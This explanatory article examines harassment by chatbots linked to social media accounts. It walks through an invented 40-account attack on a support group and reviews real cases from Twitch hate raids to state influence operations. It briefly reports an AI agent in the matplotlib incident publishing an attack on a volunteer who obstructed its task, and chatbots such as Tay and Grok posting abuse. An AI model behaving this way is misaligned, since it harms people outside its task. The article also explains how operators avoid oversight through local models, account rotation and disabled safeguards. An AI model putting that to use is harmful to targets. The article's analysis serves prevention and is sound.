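# Cyberbullying and harassment by chatbots connected to social media accounts

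## What is harassment by a connected chatbot?

Harassment by a connected chatbot is abuse that a language model writes and software sends through social media accounts. A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, that writes text in response to text. A connected chatbot is a language model that software links to one or more accounts, so it can post, reply or send private messages without a person copying the text across. Many connected chatbots do harmless work, such as answering customers' questions. With different instructions, they can send insults or threats to people who never asked to hear from them, and answer their replies.

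Harassment covers unwanted conduct that distresses, threatens or humiliates a person, and each legal system defines it differently. Cyberbullying is a narrower term for repeated, intended harm done online to someone who cannot easily defend themselves. The idea comes from research on bullying in schools, which began around 1970, and much of the policy on it still concerns children. The European Commission's *Action plan against cyberbullying* (2026) warns that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or sound, adds to the risks and may create new ones. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, which studies abuse between people online, one reason is that automation removes a limit on how much abuse one person can send, since writing it by hand takes time and some creativity.

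### Bots, chatbots and agents

Automated abuse existed before language models. A social bot is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly, though researchers disagree about how much automation the term requires. *Exploring social bots* (2024) compares several definitions. The broadest includes any account under software control, even one that a person partly runs. The strictest requires the program to produce content automatically and interact with people, with the aim of mimicking and perhaps changing human behaviour. The broad definition suits harassment better, because the abuse is no easier to bear when a person occasionally types a reply.

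According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), earlier bots followed scripts and fixed rules, while bots that use a language model produce text that fits the context and the reader. A scripted bot can resend an insult or match a keyword to a stock answer, but a connected chatbot can respond to what someone has just written.

Software usually connects a model to a social media account through APIs, which are interfaces that let one program use another. It requests text from the model through one API and posts it on the social media service through a second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as a combination of one or more models with other components, which describes this arrangement. The distinction between model and system matters because the company that trained the model often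 controls none of the other components.

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and chooses its own next steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. A simple connected chatbot waits for a message, requests a reply and posts it. An agent with the same account might search for people to contact, start a conversation and decide when to write again. Many connected chatbots are too simple to count as agents, and many agents don't use social media.

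### The parties

Most cases involve five parties:

- The operator is the person or group that sets up and runs the connected chatbot.
- The developer is the company or group that trained the language model or offers access to it.
- The app maker wrote the software that connects the model to the social media service. Sometimes this is the operator.
- The platform is the social media service on which the messages appear.
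- The target is the person on the receiving end of the abuse.

Policy work tends to divide people up differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 international experts, gave its participants definitions of developer, deployer, user and affected stakeholder drawn from American and Australian government standards. Someone who connects a model to a set of accounts at home fits none of these roles well. A deployer puts AI into products or services for an organisation, its customers or the public, and a user relies on a system without changing it much. The target would be an affected stakeholder, defined as someone whom AI outputs affect "indirectly", even though the messages are addressed to her.

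A platform that runs its own model may be both developer and operator. When an operator uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computer, the developer can't see what the operator does with it. Casper and colleagues conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure, because developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects share the job. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper about tracing agents back to the people who run them, also considers operators who mean harm. It lists scams, blackmail and impersonation among the abuses against individuals, and gives the sustained harassment of a former partner as one example.

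### An invented example

Suppose one operator uses 40 accounts on a platform to send five messages a day to each of the 400 members of an online support group for people with eating disorders. That makes 2,000 messages a day, an average of 50 per account. A person writing one message a minute would need more than 33 hours to write that many. The operator only has to pick the group, tell a model in general terms to demean its members, and leave the software running. The model then writes and sends the messages, and some members reply to them.

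### Repetition, intent and power

Whether harassment by a connected chatbot is cyberbullying depends on three elements: intent, repetition and an imbalance of power. Smith, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A thematic analysis of adolescents' perceptions of cyberbullying and cyberaggression*, give the usual definition of cyberbullying as deliberate electronic aggression, repeated over time against a person or group who cannot easily defend themselves. *Perceived Severity of Cyberbullying* explains that intent separates deliberate harm from careless hurt, repetition separates bullying from a single aggressive act, and the imbalance of power leaves the victim unable to stop it.

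Researchers agree on this definition less than its popularity suggests. Smith and colleagues cite one review that found 43 different definitions in work from 2000 to 2024, and another that found only 2 of 25 studies of adolescents included every criterion. The criteria are more useful as questions to ask about a case than as a definitive test.

Whether harassment by a chatbot is repeated can depend on whether we count the messages the target receives or the operator's actions. Each member of the support group receives 35 messages a week, but the operator may have acted only once, on the day he started the software. Pei, Wang and Chua, in *AI can be cyberbullying perpetrators* (2025), observe that a single prompt, the instruction a person gives a model, can mass-produce messages that look like persistent behaviour. It makes more sense to count the messages the target receives, because the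 target is the one harmed.

Counting by account also misses repetition when a member's five messages in a day come from five different accounts. *The impact of strain, constraints, and morality on different cyberbullying roles* distinguishes one perpetrator who posts repeatedly from other people who keep passing the material on. The UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying's *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024) likewise allows for repetition by different people, and even a single harmful post can count if others are very likely to share it. A connected chatbot adds the case in which one perpetrator uses several accounts and appears to be several people.

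The case is harder when an operator sends one insult to each of the 400 members and then stops. The usual definition of cyberbullying requires repetition, so nobody here has suffered it. The conduct may well be harassment, and it fits what Smith and colleagues call cyberaggression, a wider term for intentional harm by electronic means that requires neither repetition nor an imbalance of power.

Repetition also means that an onlooker may not recognise harassment from a single message. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates cyberbullying from hate speech, toxic language and offensive language mainly on this ground. Researchers usually judge those three one message at a time, whereas cyberbullying shows only across a series of messages to the same person. For example, a remark about someone's lunch may look harmless on its own, but it can be harassment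 when it is the fifth that day to a person in treatment for anorexia.

Intent is harder to establish. Pei and colleagues argue that it becomes diffuse once a model writes the abuse, since the harmful text may come from a manipulated prompt or a weakness in the model, with no clearly identifiable aggressor. This overstates the difficulty for the operator in the example. Someone who picks out 400 ill people and sets software to demean them intends harm, whether or not he ever reads the output and whether or not the model has intentions. He may not have intended the wording, however. If he asked only for mockery and the model produces a death threat, he meant to hurt the target but perhaps not to threaten her, and that difference may matter in law.

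Outsiders usually have to infer intent. Smith and colleagues mention that they can infer it from the perpetrator's persistence or from how a reasonable person would see the act. Persistence is weaker evidence when software sends the messages, because a person who types 35 insults in a week has decided 35 times to send one, while a program continues until somebody stops it. The evidence of intent is much stronger if an operator reads the targets' pleas and leaves the program running.

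Some recent definitions loosen the requirement of intent. The European Commission's definition covers behaviour with the "primary intention or effect" of repeatedly or continuously humiliating, excluding or harming people. The UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying notes that pupils sometimes bully out of loyalty to a group, without wanting to hurt anyone. Read literally, the Commission's wording could cover abuse that no person intended. However, the Commission wrote it mainly with children in mind, and it is a policy definition rather than a criminal offence.

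The imbalance of power used to mean physical strength or standing in a group. For online bullying, the European Commission also counts unequal digital skills, influence and access to technology. Pei and colleagues describe a shift from personal dominance to a structural imbalance, in which individuals can use AI to launch large anonymous attacks. The operator in the example might be poorer and less popular than every one of the 400. A member who blocks one account still faces 39 others and cannot tell that one person operates them all. The Cyberbullying Research Center expected chatbots to imitate a pile-on, in which many users attack one person at once, though its author had not yet seen a news report of this.

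However, automation alone does not create the imbalance. A chatbot using one account, which the target can quickly block, may be little more than a nuisance. A politician with staff to read her messages has defences that a member of the support group lacks. Abusing her can still be harassment, but the case for calling it cyberbullying is weaker.

### Four arrangements

The support-group example is the clearest of four arrangements that are easy to confuse. In it, an operator directs a connected chatbot at people in order to hurt them.

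An AI agent may also attack someone without being told to. While doing some other job for its operator, the agent publishes something hostile about a person, perhaps one who had obstructed the work. The operator did not want this, and without intent the word "cyberbullying" fits badly, even if the agent repeats the attack. The target may still be just as distressed as if the attack had been intended.

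A platform's own chatbot can also post abuse. The platform is then the operator, and sometimes also the developer, so the company that would normally remove the messages is producing them. The malice may come from ordinary users who ask the chatbot to insult somebody. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot on Twitter in 2016, was a similar case, although Microsoft did not own Twitter. Users sent Tay racist and misogynistic statements, and within about a day it was repeating them to others.

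Harassment can also take the form of impersonation on a persona site, a website where users design chatbot characters for others to talk to. A user can give a character the name and face of a classmate or a former partner. The victim may never receive a message. Instead, other people talk to the imitation, which can humiliate her by saying things she never said, and she may be the last to find out. Such a character doesn't need a social media account, so it is not a connected chatbot in the strict sense, but it also lets one person use a language model against another.

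A chatbot that insults its own user in a private chat, or encourages them to self-harm, is a different problem, because the person at risk started the conversation and nobody directed the chatbot at them.

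## How does a language model come to run a social media account?

An ordinary program has to operate the account, because a language model can't open one, read a feed or press a button itself. Each time something triggers the program, it collects the relevant posts and sends them to the model with the operator's instructions. The program then posts the text the model returns and stores the exchange for the next round.

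*Agent loop*, part of the documentation for the widely used agent program OpenClaw, gives nearly the same order: take in a message, assemble the context, run the model, use tools, and save the result. The order is the same whether the account answers customers or harasses someone.

### One message through the cycle

Suppose Maya, a member of the support group in the invented example, writes one evening that she managed to eat lunch with her colleagues.

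Maya's post triggers the operator's program. A mention, a private message or a timer could also trigger it. With a timer, she could receive abuse even if she posted nothing for a week. *Form Without Function*, a study of a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, describes a timer that fires every 30 minutes by default (*Form Without Function*, 2026). Each time, the agent checks the feed and may comment or write its own post. An account on that timer would run 48 times a day, so about one message per run would produce the 50 that each account sends in the example.

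Next, the program collects Maya's post and whatever it has stored about her. Say that on Monday another of the 40 accounts mocked her, and she answered that she was in treatment and that her sister was worried. The model has no record of this. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) explains that software outside the model can keep track of relationships and past events for the model. *OpenClaw Architecture*, an explanation of how OpenClaw works, says that the program's "memory" consists of files and that the model itself doesn't change. If all 40 accounts share these files, any of them can use what Maya told one of them.

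A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so the program may have to choose what to include. Researchers who simulate social media have tried several ways to do this. The simulated users in *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) have separate memories for past conversations, other users they have met, and opinions. *BotVerse* (2026) scores memories instead of discarding the oldest. Neither project is about harassment, but the same techniques would let a program bring up Maya's sister weeks later.

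The program then combines Maya's post, the stored exchange and the operator's standing instructions into one request to the model. The operator writes these instructions once. They can specify who the account pretends to be, its tone and its purpose, which in this case is to demean the group's members. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the program has to send the instructions and the relevant history every time. Anyone who can read the request can therefore see what the operator asked for as well as what Maya wrote.

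The model returns, for instance, two sentences that ridicule the lunch and mention her sister. It may also refuse, and a carelessly written program will post the refusal as the reply. This mistake exposed a network of Twitter accounts in 2023. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for a stock phrase from ChatGPT's refusals and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of those accounts probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT, as 76% of a sample of 100 did. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and Yang and Menczer followed those links to identify 1,140 accounts, which they named the "fox8" botnet. It mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

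If the model doesn't refuse, the program posts the text from one of the 40 accounts, and Maya sees what looks like a message from a stranger who has read her post. Some software allows a last check before posting. In OpenClaw, for example, the operator can add a component that can cancel an outgoing message. This helps a careful operator avoid mistakes, but one who wants the abuse sent has no reason to add it.

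Finally, the program stores the exchange. If Maya writes back and asks the account to stop, her message triggers another round and is given to the model along with everything else. If she doesn't reply, the program gets no new material from her, but a program that also runs on a timer will continue anyway.

### What older bots could not do

According to Yang and Menczer, scripted bots typically couldn't keep up a realistic persona or hold a natural conversation. If one had sent Maya stock insults, she could have muted the phrases, and the platform could have searched for identical messages. A language model instead writes replies specific to her, about her lunch and her sister, and words each one differently.

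The fox8 accounts show an intermediate stage, in which ChatGPT seems to have supplied convincing text for accounts that otherwise still behaved like scripted bots. Detectors of machine-written text at the time couldn't reliably tell these accounts from human ones. But the accounts followed one another in similar numbers, and their mix of original posts, replies and reposts varied far less than it did among human users.

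Later operators gave the model more to do. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an operation with more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X (formerly Twitter). The operator used Claude to write replies and to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore someone's post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users.

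Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more recent case that is closer to what a harasser would need. An operation that the company linked to an Iranian opposition group used an agent to imitate a real activist on Telegram. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that AI was involved. The operators also kept instructions in long-term memory files so that the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

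Both operations aimed at political influence, and neither is evidence that anyone has harassed people this way. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and new, so they are weak evidence of how common such systems are. The cases do show that a model can choose which posts to answer and keep up a conversation with a particular person in a consistent voice.

A scripted bot still has some advantages for an abuser. It costs very little to run, it never refuses, and no outside company processes its messages before they appear on the platform. A connected chatbot often depends on a model hosted by an outside company, which may notice the abuse.

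### Ways into an account

The way of connecting a program to an account that is most visible to the platform is its official API. The platform can see that software is posting and which registered app is responsible, and it can limit the number of messages or withdraw access. Many legitimate services, such as scheduled posting and customer support, use the API, subject to each platform's rules on automation.

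Other software operates a web browser, opening the platform's ordinary website and clicking and typing as a person would. The visit looks normal to the platform, which has to infer from the account's behaviour that no person is there.

An operator can write their own connecting program, and it can be simple. In one case Anthropic describes, someone in Bangladesh used a custom program to request fabricated news from Claude in fixed batches and a second script to queue the finished videos on YouTube, a setup that didn't need to hold a conversation.

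Ready-made agent software saves the operator most of this work. OpenClaw is the best-known example. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025, under another name, as a free personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and responds through chat apps. Many similar programs followed. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) identifies three parts they share: memory that lasts between sessions, tools such as file access and web APIs, and connections to messaging services.

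Much of an OpenClaw agent's behaviour depends on files written in ordinary sentences. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists one for operating instructions, one for persona, tone and limits on behaviour, and one for long-term memory. An operator can therefore change how the agent treats people without writing code. The software loads the long-term memory file only in private sessions, never in group chats, so an agent with this design may recall less about someone there than its operator expects.

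None of this makes OpenClaw a harassment tool. A new installation sets up a check every 30 minutes that reports to the owner (OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*), and the agent can stay silent when it has nothing to report. OpenClaw's list of chat services includes Discord, Telegram, WhatsApp and Twitch, several of them through official bot APIs, but not X, Instagram or Reddit. Leaving those sites off the list does little to keep the agent away from them, because its tools include a browser (*OpenClaw Architecture*). Add-ons can also connect it to other sites, as the one supplied by Moltbook did.

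An app maker's power to stop abuse depends on where the software runs. If it runs on the app maker's servers, the app maker can watch for abuse and close an operator's account. If the operator has downloaded an open-source program, its developers have no comparable control over that copy. They can write rules into the program, but whether an agent follows them depends on where they are written. *Form Without Function* found that agents on Moltbook carried out the instructions in their recurring checklist but did not act on those that appeared only in a reference document.

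### Hosted and local models

The program also needs access to a model. With a hosted model, every request goes to a company's servers, where the company can link it to a customer account and examine both the request and the answer. Anthropic does this partly with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. They check users' requests, as well as Claude's answers before or after delivery. Together with other analysis, they helped the company find and ban the operator with more than 100 accounts.

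An open-weight model can run on the operator's own computer instead. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) pairs agent software with a program for running models locally. The standing instructions, the target's posts and the model's answers can then all stay on one machine. The model may still refuse requests because its weights reflect its training, but only the operator sees those refusals.

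Some operators will fall between these two cases by running an open-weight model on rented servers. The company that trained the model then sees none of this activity, but the company that owns the servers could shut them down if it learned of the abuse. Writing a short insult probably doesn't require the most capable model, so a harasser may lose little by avoiding hosted models.

### Who can observe and stop each step

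The operator can observe every step and stop the program at any time, but the table assumes that he wants the abuse to continue. It therefore lists him only where nobody else has a reliable view.

| Step | Who can observe it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A post, mention or timer triggers the program | The platform can see the post or mention. A timer on the operator's computer is visible only to him. | The platform can suspend the account or withdraw API access. The target can restrict who sees her posts, which doesn't affect a timer. |
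| The program collects posts and earlier exchanges | The platform can see which posts an account requests, but not the operator's stored files. | The platform can limit how much an account reads. The target can block an account she recognises. |
| The program sends the request to the model | With a hosted model, the developer can. With a local model, only the operator can. | The developer of a hosted model can reject the request or close the customer's account. |
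| The model returns text | The same parties as for the request. An app maker can too, if the software runs on its servers. | The model can refuse. The developer of a hosted model can also withhold the answer, and an app maker's software can check it. |
| The program posts the text | The platform and the target can, as can onlookers if the post is public. | The platform can block or remove the message and suspend the account. The target can block the account. |
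| The program stores the exchange | Usually only the operator can. The platform and a hosting developer may have their own records of the parts they handled. | An app maker can delete the files if it stores them. Otherwise only the operator can. |

Anthropic points out that a social media site usually encounters an influence operation once its posts are circulating, whereas the developer of a hosted model may see it while the operator is still building it. The developer loses sight of the operation once it goes live, so Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies to learn what happened next.

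In the support-group example, the developer of a hosted model would receive about 2,000 requests a day, each with an instruction to demean someone, but might not know whether any of the answers reached a real person. The platform would see the 2,000 messages, spread over 40 accounts, and Maya would see five of them. Neither would have the standing instructions, which are probably the best evidence of what the operator intended.

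How much an intervention stops also depends on whether the platform or the developer acts. If the platform suspends one account, the other 39 can continue, but if the developer closes the operator's only customer account, all 40 stop until he finds another way to reach a model. That may not take long. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and after banning them Anthropic expected attempts to open more.

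## Has anyone used such chatbots to harass people?

People have used language models to harass others, and some have connected language models to hundreds of social media accounts. As of early December 2026, however, no publicly known case fully matches the support-group example.

In that example, a language model writes the abuse, software posts it directly through social media accounts, the operator chooses the targets, there are many targets, and they are vulnerable, meaning their age, health or situation makes abuse especially likely to hurt them. Every documented case lacks at least one of these five elements.

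In two well-known incidents, no operator is known to have set out to harass anyone. In the matplotlib incident of February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and Grok, X's own chatbot, has posted abuse at users' request.

### Hate raids without a language model

In the summer of 2021, attackers began sending bot accounts into streamers' chats on Twitch, a livestreaming site, to fill them with slurs. The attacks were called "hate raids" after Twitch's raid feature, which lets streamers who are finishing a broadcast send their viewers to another channel, normally as a friendly gesture. Many of the targets were Black or LGBTQ+ streamers. Some suspected that the attackers found them through identity tags, which Twitch had expanded that May to help viewers search for, say, transgender streamers.

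The streamers publicised the raids under the hashtag #TwitchDoBetter, and many stayed off the site on 1 September. On 9 September Twitch sued two people it knew by their usernames, CruzzControl and CreatineOverdose. It alleged that CruzzControl was responsible for nearly 3,000 bot accounts. Later that month Twitch let streamers require a verified phone number from anyone who wanted to chat.

The bots in these raids posted prepared text and didn't use a language model, but they were connected directly to accounts and attacked many chosen targets. Someone who only wants to flood a stranger with slurs doesn't need a chatbot. A model could have replied to what each streamer said, but that would have added little in a chat moving too fast to read.

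### GPT-4chan

The best-known early case of a language model posting abuse by itself came in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, further trained GPT-J, an open-weight model, on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racism and extremism. He named the result GPT-4chan and connected it to /pol/ with a program that posted and replied without anyone checking the text. He didn't tell the board's users.

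By Kilcher's count, his bots posted about 15,000 times in one day, roughly a tenth of the board's traffic, and more than 30,000 times in all. He revealed the experiment in a video on 3 June 2022.

Some users had already become suspicious because the board shows a flag for each poster's country, and somebody under the Seychelles flag seemed to be in every thread at all hours. Many of this poster's replies were also blank. People on /pol/ often reply with a picture and no words, and the model had learned to leave out the words but couldn't supply the picture. Users argued about whether the poster was a bot, a team of people or a government. Kilcher said he was also running other copies of the bot that users didn't single out.

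The experiment divided AI researchers. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who studies the safety of medical AI, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent, and that no research ethics board would have allowed it. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a statement condemning the deployment, and more than 300 people signed it. The signatories accepted that there are good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but did not accept that these reasons justified releasing the bots on unsuspecting forum users.

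Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that /pol/ was already full of such text and that nobody had shown the bots did harm. He had also put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which restricted access and then disabled downloads.

Kilcher's defence has some force for regular users of /pol/, who had chosen to read a board where insults are normal. It would not help someone who ran the same program on a support group. GPT-4chan had the language model and the direct connection, although 4chan has no user accounts in the usual sense. Its bots replied to whoever was in a thread rather than to chosen targets. Still, several months before ChatGPT was released, one person with an open-weight model had automated everything from reading a post to publishing an abusive reply.

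### Chatbots that posed as a victim

The clearest criminal case is *United States v. Florence*, though the harassment worked quite differently. According to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, a 2025 press release from the US Attorney's Office in Massachusetts, from 2008 to 2024 James Florence Jr. harassed more than a dozen women he knew, using 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. He posted thousands of fake sexual images of the women, often with their names and home addresses, and urged strangers to contact them.

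Florence also set up at least three chatbots with the name, picture and personal details of one victim, a university professor. The chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with strangers, told them how to contact or find her, and invited men to her home for sex. *Incident 916* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, identifies two of the services as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, both persona sites.

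The chatbots were on the persona sites, where visitors could talk to them, and nothing in the press release indicates that Florence had also connected them to his 62 social media accounts. Prosecutors did describe the people who talked to the chatbots as users of social media platforms, which could suggest such a connection. The danger to the professor came from what visitors to the sites might do with her address.

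The chatbots still saved Florence work, because they could answer strangers while he slept. Without them, he would have had to pose as the professor himself in each conversation. The AI Incident Database dates his use of AI to around 2017, but he can't have used the chatbots that early, because both persona sites opened in 2023.

Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts under the federal cyberstalking statute and one count of possessing child sexual abuse material. On 23 July 2025, Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him to nine years in prison, followed by ten years of supervised release. Florence had also hacked into victims' accounts, and the chatbots were a small part of what he did, so his prison sentence is little guide to how a court would punish harassment by chatbot alone. Many of the women were still receiving threatening messages from strangers when the court sentenced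 him, ten months after his arrest.

### Campaigns against critics and dissidents

AI developers have reported several cases in which people used, or tried to use, a language model against named individuals. Most of the operators appear to work for or with the Chinese state, and most of the targets are its critics.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably from China, that the company named Sneer Review. One of its targets was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. Accounts linked to the operation posted a video that falsely accused her of appearing in a pornographic film. The operators then had ChatGPT write 220 short comments in English and Urdu to make it look as though many people were reacting. The video had 199 comments on TikTok, so ChatGPT probably wrote most of them.

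This resembles the imitation pile-on that the Cyberbullying Research Center had expected from chatbots. However, the operators also used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own work, and the tasks it listed included logging into each account and checking its activity. This suggests that people posted the comments by hand.

OpenAI banned the account of someone linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports on a much larger effort, which they called "cyber special operations". According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of fake accounts. They listed more than 100 tactics, including trolling dissidents' posts and targeting their mental health.

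Some of the campaigns concentrated on one person:

- More than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments about a pro-Taiwan user of X. The operators also sent this user terrorist images by direct message and filed false complaints.
- Operators insulted the dissident Hui Bo until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X was restricting his account when OpenAI checked in November 2025.
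- Operators spread a false obituary of the activist Jie Lijian, together with photographs of a gravestone.

These descriptions come from the operators, who had reason to exaggerate when reporting to their superiors. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of them, but it found posts that closely matched several. For instance, an account on X calling itself Jie's funeral committee had posted an obituary in August 2023.

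The attack on the pro-Taiwan user is closer to the support-group example than any other case here in the number of accounts and the persistence of the abuse, but the role of AI is much less clear. The progress reports mentioned using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing content, and said teams had experimented with open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't verify this, and the posts it found didn't appear to come from its own models. A language model may have written some of the insults, but the operators had hundreds of staff and didn't need one. Jie's obituary appeared before DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5 existed.

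Another group came closer to combining abuse with automation. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI describes accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The users asked ChatGPT for short insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. OpenAI doesn't report that they ever used a model to send abuse through automated accounts. A second group of accounts in the same report obtained large batches of short comments, some meant to harass Chinese dissidents.

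People can also use a model to help choose targets. Anthropic found that the Chinese government had used Claude to rate social media posts for political sensitivity and pick out people for what officials called "control", according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Claude was reportedly used for surveillance, with no suggestion that it wrote to the people it picked.

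OpenAI judges most of these operations by how far their posts spread, using the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. It gave the operation that targeted Li Ying the lowest rating. The cyber special operations also look unsuccessful by this standard. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

This is a sensible way to measure propaganda, but it can miss harassment, because an insult can hurt its target even if nobody else sees it. The progress reports claimed that some dissidents had posted less or stopped altogether, and OpenAI says such claims should be taken seriously. However, the accounts of Li, Hui and the pro-Taiwan user were still active at the end of November 2025.

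### Accounts run by AI agents

In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had deployed hundreds of AI agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). These operations had the technical parts missing from the campaigns against dissidents. American officials and security researchers told the newspaper that the agents had opened networks of fake accounts by themselves and filled them with false political posts. The groups used Chinese open-weight models and had turned off the safeguards in most cases.

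The Iranian campaign comes closest to harassment because its agents tagged particular people. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the article, the accounts posed as ordinary residents of big American cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed these accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026. The officials described an attempt to sway opinion and mentioned no insults or threats against the people tagged.

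One of the Israeli groups was IntelEye, a private company in Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents running on a DeepSeek model. About 1,000 of the accounts worked. Sellek denied that the company runs influence campaigns and called the project defensive research into how people could misuse such models. He added that the agents' comments hadn't attracted much engagement. An American official said instead that the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves and used them to comment on the coming Israeli election. Even if Sellek is right, the agents controlled 25 times as many working accounts as the operator in the support-group example.

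Other groups have built large networks too. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic had found nine influence operations run by people from countries including Russia, Iran and Turkey. The operators had created hundreds of accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary people and used them to amplify the same political view.

None of these operations is known to have held long private conversations with people to hurt them. The closest parallel is a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that OpenAI described in a February 2026 report. The scammers advertised on social media to young Indonesian men. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, the scammers used staff and automated messages to keep up the romance, then pressed the men for money. Judging by their own records, the scammers were dealing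 with hundreds of men at a time, though OpenAI couldn't verify the number.

The scam needed people as well as software, and its victims had clicked on an advertisement, whereas Maya only posted in her support group. But a language model did help the scammers manipulate many people in private at once. A harasser's task would be easier in one respect, because he doesn't have to win anyone's trust.

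### Why is there no complete case?

Every element of the support-group example has appeared somewhere, but that doesn't show that anyone has combined them. No complete case is public, possibly because such attacks are rare, victims don't recognise them, or nobody is keeping track.

Such harassment is plausibly rare, because many abusers have one target, often someone they know, and can do great harm by hand with a few fake accounts. In June 2026, for example, a man appeared in court over an alleged months-long campaign against a college student in Georgia. The allegations in WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) include fake accounts, racist messages and nude images. AI's reported role was to make the images. The groups that have built large networks mostly wanted political influence or money, which they would not get from a model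 that insults strangers.

Such harassment may be more common than the lack of cases suggests, because people have only recently had the tools for it and criminal cases take time to become public. OpenClaw, for instance, is only about a year old. Florence had been harassing women for about 16 years when the police arrested him, and he was sentenced ten months later. If someone began using an agent to harass people in the spring of 2026, there might be no public record of it yet.

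Victims may also be unable to tell that a model is involved. The users of /pol/ became suspicious because one poster was everywhere and left blank replies, and refusals posted by mistake exposed the fox8 botnet. A system without these obvious faults could easily pass for a group of cruel people. American intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers investigated the agent campaigns that the *Times* reported, but someone who receives abuse in a support group usually has nobody to investigate it.

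This explains a lack of known small cases better than a lack of known large ones. If all 400 members of a support group received abuse every day, they would tell each other about it, as the streamers on Twitch did. They might never learn that a language model had written the messages, but they would know that the group was under attack, and some would probably say so in public. An operator who used the same system against one former partner could go unnoticed for much longer.

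There is good evidence for the third explanation, that nobody is keeping track. On 14 November 2026, J. Nathan Matias (2026), who studies online behaviour at Cornell University, was still asking on Mastodon for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asking whether anyone was collecting them. He expected both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common, but the only example he linked to was the matplotlib incident.

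Existing collections aren't designed to find these cases. The AI Incident Database normally lists a new incident only if it has been reported elsewhere, so a victim whose story never reaches the press or a court may not appear in it. Its entry on Florence has only two reports attached. An automatic classifier filed the case under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", so someone browsing the database by category for harassment could miss it.

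Developers' reports have a similar gap. Anthropic sorted the misuse in its September 2026 report into seven areas, none of which is harassment: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). OpenAI put the Chinese campaigns against dissidents under covert influence operations. A man who used a chatbot to torment his former partner would fit none of these categories well, and a company that reports only its most notable cases might leave him out anyway.

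Most likely, large attacks with all five elements are still rare or have not yet happened, and some smaller ones have gone unrecognised or unrecorded. Nobody can estimate how many because of the gaps that would hide such cases.

The table compares the main cases, including the romance scam, with the five elements.

| Case | Language model | Direct connection to accounts | Chosen targets | Many targets | Vulnerable targets |
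|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch hate raids, 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably. Many belonged to groups that often face abuse. |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Yes | Yes, though 4chan has no ordinary user accounts | No | Yes | Not known |
| Florence, sentenced 2025 | Yes, against one victim | No. The chatbots sat on persona sites. | Yes | More than a dozen women, but the chatbots imitated only one | Some. Two were minors when the harassment began. |
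| Sneer Review's attack on Mahrang Baloch, 2025 | Yes | Probably not. People seem to have run the accounts. | Yes | No | Not known |
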